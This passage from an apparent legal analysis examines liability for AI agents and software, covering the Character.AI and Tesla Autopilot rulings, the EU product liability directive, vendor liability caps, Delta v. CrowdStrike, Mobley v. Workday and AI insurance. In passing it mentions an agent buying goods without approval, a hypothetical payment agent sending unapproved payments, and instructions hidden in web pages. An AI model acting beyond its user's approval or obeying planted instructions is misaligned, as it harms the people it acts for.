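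*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known chatbot ruling on this question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app's role-playing chatbots. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue (*Order*, 2025).

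Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide and to design choices, such as failing to confirm users' ages and giving the chatbots human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. Other courts had already disagreed over whether social media platforms were products.

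This distinction should help claimants more against agents than against chatbots. Ordering medication or deleting a file is an action, so a claimant can challenge the software that allowed it without objecting to any idea. A claim over an agent's bad advice would be harder to make.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. Judge Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech. But she found that they had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words were speech. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in an earlier case that people who leave a decision to AI may not be making an expressive choice.

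The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. This objection is serious for chatbots, since people have a right to read things that might harm them, but it matters less for agents, because actions such as transferring money are not speech in any ordinary sense. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

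No appeals court reviewed the *Garcia* ruling, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Judge Bloom had cited *Garcia* in the Tesla case, but only on whether a user's knowledge of a danger defeats a failure-to-warn claim. A New York appeals court was less receptive to product claims in *Patterson v. Meta* (July 2025), which concerned algorithms that had allegedly recommended racist material to a mass shooter. It held that platforms' immunity for users' posts barred the claims, and that the First Amendment would protect the recommendations even without that immunity. The immunity would not obviously cover an agent's own actions. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that courts have not definitively classified AI as a product.

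### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, with a limit of 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

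According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It did not alert McGee to them or brake. Tesla's manual limited the steering feature to highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.

The car was also supposed to lock inattentive drivers out of Autopilot. McGee was locked out 23 times in three months, and he often restored Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla's records showed the misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his access.

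The claimants proposed three alternative designs: restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, using a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braking automatically for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that these features were not widely available in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. It adds that more sensitive braking could make a car stop for nonexistent hazards and be hit from behind.

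This argument is good on braking but weaker on restricting Autopilot to certain roads. Autopilot already used a lower speed limit off highways, so it had some way of distinguishing highways from other roads. Tesla could apparently have used the same information to stop Autopilot from switching on off highways. Causation was less certain, because the claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

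### The marketing evidence

Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had released a partly staged video in which it said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. In a 2017 talk, chief executive Elon Musk said owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. He also claimed that cars with Autopilot were safer than human drivers. Tesla's own surveys showed that a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

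There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy. He knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it. But he described Autopilot as a "copilot" and had expected it to stop for a parked car.

Judge Bloom dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. She still considered Tesla's marketing when deciding whether the danger of trusting Autopilot was obvious. The test is whether the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person, so it did not matter whether McGee had seen or believed the advertising. The name "Autopilot" was also part of the design argument, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

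An overstated safety claim can therefore help someone who never saw it. The injured patient in the hospital example could not sue for misrepresentation if nobody had relied on the vendor's statement, but the patient's lawyers could still use it to show that the hospital's staff had no obvious reason to distrust the agent.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The claimants had sued McGee separately, and that case settled, according to Fortune (2025). Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million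 before trial.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the injuries and said that hearing Musk's statements had prejudiced the jury. Tesla also argued that Florida law capped punitive damages at three times its share of compensatory damages, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. It asked the judge to cut the compensatory award to $69 million at most, and argued that the Constitution limited punitive damages to its share of that award. If Tesla won on both of these last points, it would owe about $46 million, less than the settlement it had refused.

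Judge Bloom denied the motion in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

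The punitive award is probably the part of the verdict most at risk. It is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, for a crash that the jury blamed mostly on the driver. Without it, the finding that Autopilot was defective would still stand, but Tesla would owe less than a fifth as much.

### How far warnings protected Tesla

Tesla argued that every driver knows to watch the road, that it had given extensive warnings, and that better warnings would have made no difference because McGee never read the manual. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which is narrower than distracted driving. Distracted driving is obviously dangerous, but she thought reasonable people could disagree about whether relying on Autopilot in this way was obviously dangerous.

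The car's screen displayed messages instructing McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The messages did not mention that he might kill someone if he didn't, so the judge considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention injury and death, and its wording appeared accurate and clear. In Florida, a user's failure to read a warning usually defeats the claim. But the claimants' expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so the judge left the jury to decide whether Tesla was partly to blame for McGee not reading it.

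Tesla's argument would be strong if McGee had sued, because he admitted that he was responsible for driving safely. In most states, a driver who bears most of the fault would recover nothing, according to Marquette University Law School. The argument is much weaker against bystanders, who had no chance to read a warning or stay out of the car. Tesla could also have used the software to enforce its advice about unsuitable roads. An AI agent vendor is in a similar position if it tells customers in its terms to check every action but advertises that they can walk away from the computer.

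### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, acted against Tesla over its marketing and did not need a crash to do so. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made these claims.

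Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). An administrative judge ruled against the company and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

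Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing, and that the DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026. Tesla satisfied the regulator by changing its wording and did not have to restrict where the software worked or improve how it monitored drivers. The new wording may make drivers more careful, but it would not have stopped Autopilot from switching on in Key Largo.

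### Where the comparison with agents holds and fails

Like Tesla with Autopilot, many agent vendors sell software that saves people effort but rely on those same people to catch its mistakes. As the software improves, users have less reason to pay attention. Vendors can often see this inattention in their own data. Tesla's records showed repeated lockouts, and an agent vendor's logs might show a customer approving 300 payments a day at two seconds each.

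The Tesla cases differ most from agent cases in the kind of harm. They involved death and serious injury, while agent failures often cause users to lose money or data. The economic loss rule usually bars product liability claims for lost money, as it does in negligence. The US Supreme Court applied it in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about a product that had damaged only itself, and most states have similar rules. The payment vendor's customers would therefore probably recover nothing in strict product liability either.

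Customers of AI agents also differ from drivers in how much chance they have to intervene. McGee was in the driver's seat and could have braked at any time. A customer whose agent works overnight, or takes several actions a minute, has no comparable chance, so the vendor would find it harder to blame the customer. But a customer who had an hour to read a payment request and approved it anyway would have less excuse than a driver with seconds to react.

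Autopilot also had a fixed task. Traffic laws and engineering standards describe safe driving, and most jurors have driven. An agent may book travel and edit a database on the same day, and there may be no accepted standard for either task. Claimants should do better when the failure is clear. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light without examining the car's inner workings. Making a payment without a promised approval is a similarly clear failure, but it is harder to tell whether an agent negotiated a contract badly.

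### The EU's new directive

The EU has settled in legislation much of what US courts are still debating. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes information itself and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

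Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, so a safety claim can raise the standard it has to meet. Warnings can't lower that standard as easily, because it depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect. If a vendor stops advertising that pharmacists review every unusual dose, patients may no longer be entitled to expect that review, but they can still expect hospital software to catch a tenfold overdose. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as an operator losing concentration, so a European court would treat inattention like McGee's as foreseeable.

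For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. This could matter for companies that sell guardrails separately. Makers remain liable if their AI system develops unexpected behaviour that causes harm, and they are responsible for defects that arise through their own updates. An attacker's exploiting a defect, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, does not reduce the maker's liability.

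The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and may require it to compile new documents. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The presumption would also apply if the product lacked a logging function that the law requires.

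If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In most member states, it can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect.

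The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If an agent's model was defective, an injured person could claim full compensation from either the vendor or the model's developer, and no contract can limit that right.

But only natural persons can claim, and the directive doesn't cover most business losses. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. If an agent wrecked a freelance photographer's computer and wiped its disk, the directive could cover the family photographs, and the computer if the photographer also used it privately, but not the pictures taken for clients. It also excludes purely financial loss, even for consumers. The payment vendor's customers would therefore get nothing under the directive and would have to rely on other national law,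 such as contract law.

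## Contracts, liability caps and insurance

The payment vendor's customers lost only money, so they probably couldn't recover their losses under negligence or product liability law. Contract law does cover financial loss, and every customer has a contract with the vendor. But the vendor wrote the contract, and the standard terms can remove most of the protection its advertising seemed to offer.

### How a safety claim becomes a warranty

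Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Mere opinion and praise do not create a warranty, much as puffery does not count in deception law.

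Advertising can create an express warranty. In *Keith v. Buchanan* (1985), a California appeals court held that brochures describing a sailboat as seaworthy had done so. The buyer did not have to prove that he had relied on the brochures, because the seller had the burden of proving that they had played no part in the bargain.

The promise "No payment leaves without approval" is at least as specific as "seaworthy". The first unapproved payment would breach this warranty, however carefully the vendor had built the approval check. The customer could claim the difference between the agent's promised value and its actual value, plus consequential losses that the vendor had reason to foresee, such as the missing $30,000.

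The UCC may not apply to an AI agent, because it covers goods and an agent usually runs on the vendor's servers. Courts have often applied the UCC to packaged software but are less sure about online services. Ordinary contract law also enforces specific promises, but the customer would have to show that the promise was a term of the contract and not just advertising.

### Disclaimers and entire-agreement clauses

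Most software contracts state that the vendor provides the product "as is". This disclaimer removes the warranties that the law would otherwise imply, such as the warranty that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. It does not cancel an express warranty in the same document if the two conflict.

Vendors therefore add an entire-agreement clause, which states that the written contract is the whole deal. A court will then usually ignore the website and anything the salesperson said. This leaves the approval promise outside the contract, so no express warranty conflicts with the disclaimer.

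A customer with bargaining power can insist on putting the promise into the contract. Business Law Today (2024) advises businesses to get warranties on an AI system's functionality, performance and accuracy, so they have a remedy if the system falls short of what the vendor promised "formally or informally". Vendors seldom seem to offer such warranties unprompted. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that only 17% of sampled AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally.

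According to TermScout, a company that rates contracts, 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors. Mack's article, the original source of these and other widely repeated TermScout figures, doesn't give the number or date of the AI contracts, so the seven-point difference may mean little. It also doesn't give a typical size for the caps, though some articles citing the data say that vendors cap liability at a month's fees.

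Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), an older analysis of TermScout data, used 880 vendors' standard forms and 289 negotiated agreements. It treated the negotiated agreements as the better guide to normal terms, because a standard form shows only what the vendor would like. Negotiated terms are more relevant to large buyers than to the payment vendor's customers, who pay $12,000 a year and probably sign the standard form.

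### What vendors advertise and what they sign

OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* that it builds its products to maximise helpfulness and freedom "while ensuring safety", within a system of "responsible guardrails". Its *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Under these terms, a shopper would be responsible if an agent bought eggs without asking, as Operator did in 2025. Users must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task. Tesla's customers must likewise supervise Autopilot, which they also bought to save effort. OpenAI's users must take any payment errors to their bank or payment provider.

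OpenAI's business terms limit a customer's recovery to what it paid in the previous twelve months and send disputes to arbitration, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and tells customers to use them "at your own risk", as quoted by ConductAtlas. Agents are often new enough to fall under such a clause, and OpenAI's agent Operator launched as a research preview.

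Anthropic advertises strong safeguards for its Fable 5.2 model. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business use of its models and related tools. A clause reproduced by ConductAtlas excludes consequential damages, including lost profits and lost business, with a stated exception. Cohere, another model developer, combines a similar exclusion with a cap of twelve months' fees. Both companies' limits apply to vendor and customer alike, but a faulty agent can cost the customer far more than a customer's breach is likely to cost the vendor.

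Vendors offer some protection through indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's costs if a third party sues. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that its output infringed intellectual property, but the protection lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. This gives customers a reason to leave filters on. The indemnity would not help a payment agent's customer, whose loss has nothing to do with intellectual property.

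### What a one-year cap does to the payment vendor

Suppose the payment vendor caps its liability to each customer at one year's fee, or $12,000. The 100 injured customers lose $30,000 each, but the vendor owes them at most $1.2 million in total. The separate approval gate would reduce the number of injured customers to ten and the vendor's maximum liability to $120,000. The gate would save the vendor up to $1.08 million but cost $1.2 million.

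The vendor would therefore be $120,000 a year worse off for building a gate that prevents $2.7 million in losses.

| Cap per customer | Vendor owes without the gate | Vendor owes with the gate | Saving from the gate | Worth $1.2 million to the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 (one year's fee) | $1.2 million | $120,000 | $1.08 million | No |
| $24,000 (two years' fees) | $2.4 million | $240,000 | $2.16 million | Yes |
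| No cap | $3 million | $300,000 | $2.7 million | Yes |

The vendor would break even on the gate with a cap of about $13,300, or a little over 13 months' fees, so a small change in one clause could decide whether it builds the gate. But these figures assume that every injured customer claims and wins. If only 40% did, the gate would save the vendor $1.08 million even with no cap, and the vendor still would not build it.

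An exclusion of consequential damages could further reduce what the vendor owes. If a court treated the misdirected $30,000 as a consequential loss, the customer might recover only the difference between what the agent was worth and what it would have been worth had it worked as promised.

Vendors have a fair reason to want some limit on liability. A vendor may not know, as the customer does, whether the customer's invoices are for $500 or $5 million, so unlimited liability would force it to charge small customers for the risks of large ones. But a cap based on fees doesn't reflect the size of the payments either. A cap tied to the largest payment the customer lets the agent make would fit the risk better. Large buyers often negotiate higher caps for specific risks such as data breaches.

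### When a cap fails

Courts do not enforce liability caps against every claim. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code voids contract terms that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this also applies to terms that only limit the damages for a wilful wrong. But businesses can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, so a vendor that merely fails to keep its approval promise can probably rely on its cap.

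If the vendor knew that unapproved payments were going out and kept advertising that none did, customers who had relied on the advertisement could sue for fraud. If all 100 succeeded, the vendor would owe the full $3 million. The gate would then be worth building, although correcting the advertisement would again be cheaper.

Many states also refuse to enforce liability caps in cases of gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm monitoring company failed to pass on signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. Its contract limited its liability, but New York's highest court held that the limit would not protect the company if a jury found it grossly negligent. An agent vendor whose staff ignored repeated alerts would run the same risk of losing its cap.

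Consumers have more protection than businesses. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act voids any waiver of the rights it gives people who buy for personal or household use. In the EU, a 1993 directive makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers. German courts generally refuse to enforce standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

A cap also binds only the parties to the contract. It does not limit the penalties a regulator can seek or what a patient injured by the hospital's medication agent could claim from the vendor.

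### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

A dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, is a current test of a liability cap after a software failure. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. According to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), a lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, which is less than 2% of Delta's claimed losses.

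In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta pursue much of its lawsuit against CrowdStrike (KSL, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*). The surviving claims include gross negligence, which Georgia courts do not let a contract excuse. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error in its update if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike forced the update through an unauthorised back door (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*).

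The judge rejected Delta's claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently induced it to sign through statements made before their contract of June 30, 2022, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta had already dropped its claims under product liability and Georgia consumer law. Its best chance of escaping the cap is therefore to prove how badly CrowdStrike behaved, and CrowdStrike's earlier promises matter much less.

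In 2025 the court ruled only that Delta's allegations, if true, would support its claims. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a trial, a settlement or a ruling on whether the cap applies.

Even a win for Delta might not help the payment vendor's customers much. CrowdStrike's update failed so widely that one test would have revealed the fault. The payment agent fails once in 10,000 payments, so one test would almost certainly miss the fault. Failing to run tens of thousands of tests may be careless, but it is harder to call that an extreme lack of care. A court is therefore more likely to uphold a cap when the failure is rare, even if the total loss is large.

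Delta's passengers had signed no contract with CrowdStrike, so its liability cap did not bind them. A federal court in Texas still dismissed their lawsuit against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because a federal airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The passengers have had more success against Delta, which used the software. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 another federal judge let them pursue some claims against the airline.

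### Reaching the vendor directly in *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a software vendor over decisions its customers made with its help. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday, and every company rejected him, sometimes within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023, but not the employers.

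Federal employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents, which here means people or companies that act for them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be such an agent. She reasoned that an employer cannot "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" hiring to someone else (quoted in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). The plaintiff, Mobley, had alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. The seller of a spreadsheet that only applied an employer's own age filter would not be an agent.

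Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a vendor such as Workday can be an employer's agent even though employers cannot see how its software scores people. On Chang's reading, the law requires only that the employer have a right to control the agent, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can switch off features, override results or end the contract. Chang would also treat a vendor as an agent if recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations.

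A vendor's advertising could help prove that its product makes some of the screening decisions. Chang suggests that applicants cite a vendor's claim that its product cuts screening time by a stated percentage, because a recruiter who spends much less time on each file may not be making an independent decision. A vendor that sells an agent as a way to save labour would find it harder to argue in court that people made all the decisions.

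The case against Workday has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let applicants over forty join a nationwide age claim. In March 2026 she ruled that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants from screening that disadvantages older people, even if nobody intended it (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed a disability claim and claims under California law to proceed. Workday told reporters at the time that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

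Workday wants to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing is due on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated.

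If the applicants win, their choice of whom to sue will greatly affect who bears the loss. If they sued the employer, the employer can try to recover from the vendor, but a liability cap in the contract between the two may leave the employer with most of the loss. If they sued the vendor, the vendor must pay the judgment and then try to recover from the employer, and it would bear the whole loss if the employer went bankrupt.

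Chang argues that indemnities can redistribute this cost, as they already do in other service industries. That may be too optimistic for discrimination claims. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let an employer that had broken federal discrimination law make unions share the cost. Appeals courts have disagreed over whether a contract can shift liability for disability discrimination. The Fourth Circuit refused to allow it in 2010, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed it in 2017.

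*Mobley* does not help the payment vendor's customers, because they agreed to the cap and no similar statute makes the vendor liable for lost payments. The case matters most for agents that screen job applicants, because a statute gives those applicants a direct claim.

### The exclusions insurers introduced

Insurance can cover some of the remaining liability. Many older policies do not mention AI, so a vendor could argue that they cover an agent's mistakes like any others, but insurers have started to rule out that argument.

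In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in Verisk's standard policy forms, which many US insurers use. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury connected with generative AI from a general liability policy. A narrower version removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim that arises from using, developing or deploying AI.

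Verisk's broad exclusion could leave the vendor of the hospital's medication agent without general liability cover for a patient's overdose, which is a bodily injury. It would matter less to the payment vendor, since general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. That vendor would rely mainly on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses from faulty professional services, and an exclusion like Berkley's could remove that cover.

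### Cover written for agents

Other insurers now sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests the AI system before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the system later performs worse than it did in that test. The policy might cover losses from a payment agent whose failure rate rose from one in 10,000 payments to one in 1,000, but it might not if the rate had stayed at one in 10,000, because the insurer had accepted that rate at the start.

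The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links insurance to its AIUC-1 standard. For certification, a vendor must show an outside auditor its safeguards in areas such as security, safety and reliability, pass technical tests, and repeat those tests during the year. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance this way. These insurers want evidence that a guardrail works, which is more than most customers can demand before they sign a contract.

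A vendor that makes a false statement about safety to an insurer can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrator access, but Travelers said the manufacturer used it only to protect the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as though it had never existed. If the payment vendor told an insurer that every payment waits for approval, it could lose its insurance when an unapproved payment led to a claim.

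California law bars insurers from covering wilful wrongdoing, and from paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. An insurer therefore could not pay any such penalties imposed on OpenAI in California's current case.

Insurance premiums can also affect whether the payment vendor builds its gate. Suppose an insurer covers the vendor's capped liability and charges expected claims plus 30% for its own costs and profit. The premium would be $1.56 million a year without the gate and $156,000 with it. An insured vendor would save about $1.4 million in premiums by building the gate, more than the $1.2 million it costs. But the vendor's cheapest choice would be to skip both the gate and the insurance and pay the expected $1.2 million in claims itself. It would therefore probably build the gate only if customers refused to buy from an uninsured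 vendor.

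## Which engineering work liability rewards

A vendor can correct a false safety claim by improving the safeguard or by weakening the claim, and weakening the claim is usually much cheaper. For the payment vendor in the earlier example, the separate approval gate would cost $1.2 million a year. Changing "no payment leaves without approval" to "99.99% of payments wait for approval" would cost almost nothing, but customers would still lose $3 million a year.

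### What an honest claim is worth to buyers

The best argument for deception law is that truthful claims let buyers pay for safety. Each of the vendor's 2,000 customers can expect to lose $1,500 a year without the gate and $150 with it, so the gate saves each customer $1,350 and costs $600 per customer. Suppose the vendor charges $12,000 without a gate and a rival charges $12,600 with one. Counting expected losses, the vendor's agent costs $13,500 a year and the rival's costs $12,750. Customers who know both failure rates should choose the rival, and the vendor will have to build a gate or lose business.

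Customers also have to believe the rival. A customer that can't inspect the gate should pay the extra $600 only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the gate works as described, because 44% of $1,350 is about $600. Deception law makes lying riskier, so customers have more reason to trust such claims and honest vendors can more easily charge for better engineering.

But customers may not understand an honest claim. "99.99%" sounds excellent, and a small business may not work out that it means a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing $30,000. Vendors can also decline to publish a figure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability after an accident.

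Honest claims help third parties even less. If each of the agent's mistakes cost a stranger $30,000 and the customer nothing, the gate would still prevent $2.7 million of harm, but a self-interested customer would pay nothing extra for it. Hugging Face was in the stranger's position because OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay for stronger sandboxes.

### When only some losses lead to payment

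Negligence law protects some of these strangers, and a vendor can't escape it by rewording an advertisement. The gate easily passes the Hand formula, but the vendor's incentive depends on what it expects to pay, and many losses never lead to payment. Some victims never learn that an agent caused the harm, some can't prove it, and others have their claims blocked by the economic loss rule. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people harmed by AI legal services often turned to AI because they couldn't get the legal help they would now need to sue.

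If the vendor pays damages for one loss in three, the gate saves it $0.9 million a year. The gate costs $1.2 million, so the vendor doesn't build it.

Larger awards can restore the incentive. If a fraction *q* of losses leads to payment, courts would have to multiply each award by 1/*q* to make the vendor's expected bill match the harm. With *q* at one third, they would triple the damages, and the gate would again save the vendor $2.7 million. For this gate, any multiplier above about 1.33 would be enough to restore the incentive.

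The False Claims Act already lets the government recover three times its losses. In ordinary lawsuits, the nearest equivalent is punitive damages, which usually require malice or recklessness, so a merely careless vendor wouldn't owe them. Courts would also have to estimate *q*. If they tripled damages when every loss already led to payment, a vendor might spend up to $3 to prevent $1 of harm.

### When the harm is larger than the company

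Larger awards don't help if the company can't pay them, because it has no financial reason to care about the part of its liability that exceeds its assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose the payment vendor is worth $50 million, and a separate flaw in its agent has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing $500 million in losses. The expected loss is $2.5 million a year, so it would be worth spending $1.2 million a year to remove the flaw. But the vendor can lose only the $50 million it has, so its own expected loss is $250,000 a year. It would leave the flaw in place even if it were certain to lose in court and the damages were tripled.

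Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that takes more care is more likely to owe nothing. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The first three columns below use his figures, and the last two follow from them.

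| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss if always liable | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million including its expected loss, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, since it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would still do better to choose the basic one and risk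 bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the better programmes, but on his figures it gives the developer a financial reason to choose only the advanced one.

He also warns that a company already facing a ruinous judgment may take more risks, because success could save it and another disaster would cost it little more.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for companies that couldn't pay the damages they might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums make a company pay for expected losses in advance, and that the law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy it. An insurer covering the whole $500 million loss would charge the payment vendor at least $2.5 million a year, so removing the flaw for $1.2 million would become worthwhile. Cover on that scale is hard to find. CSIS's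 *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

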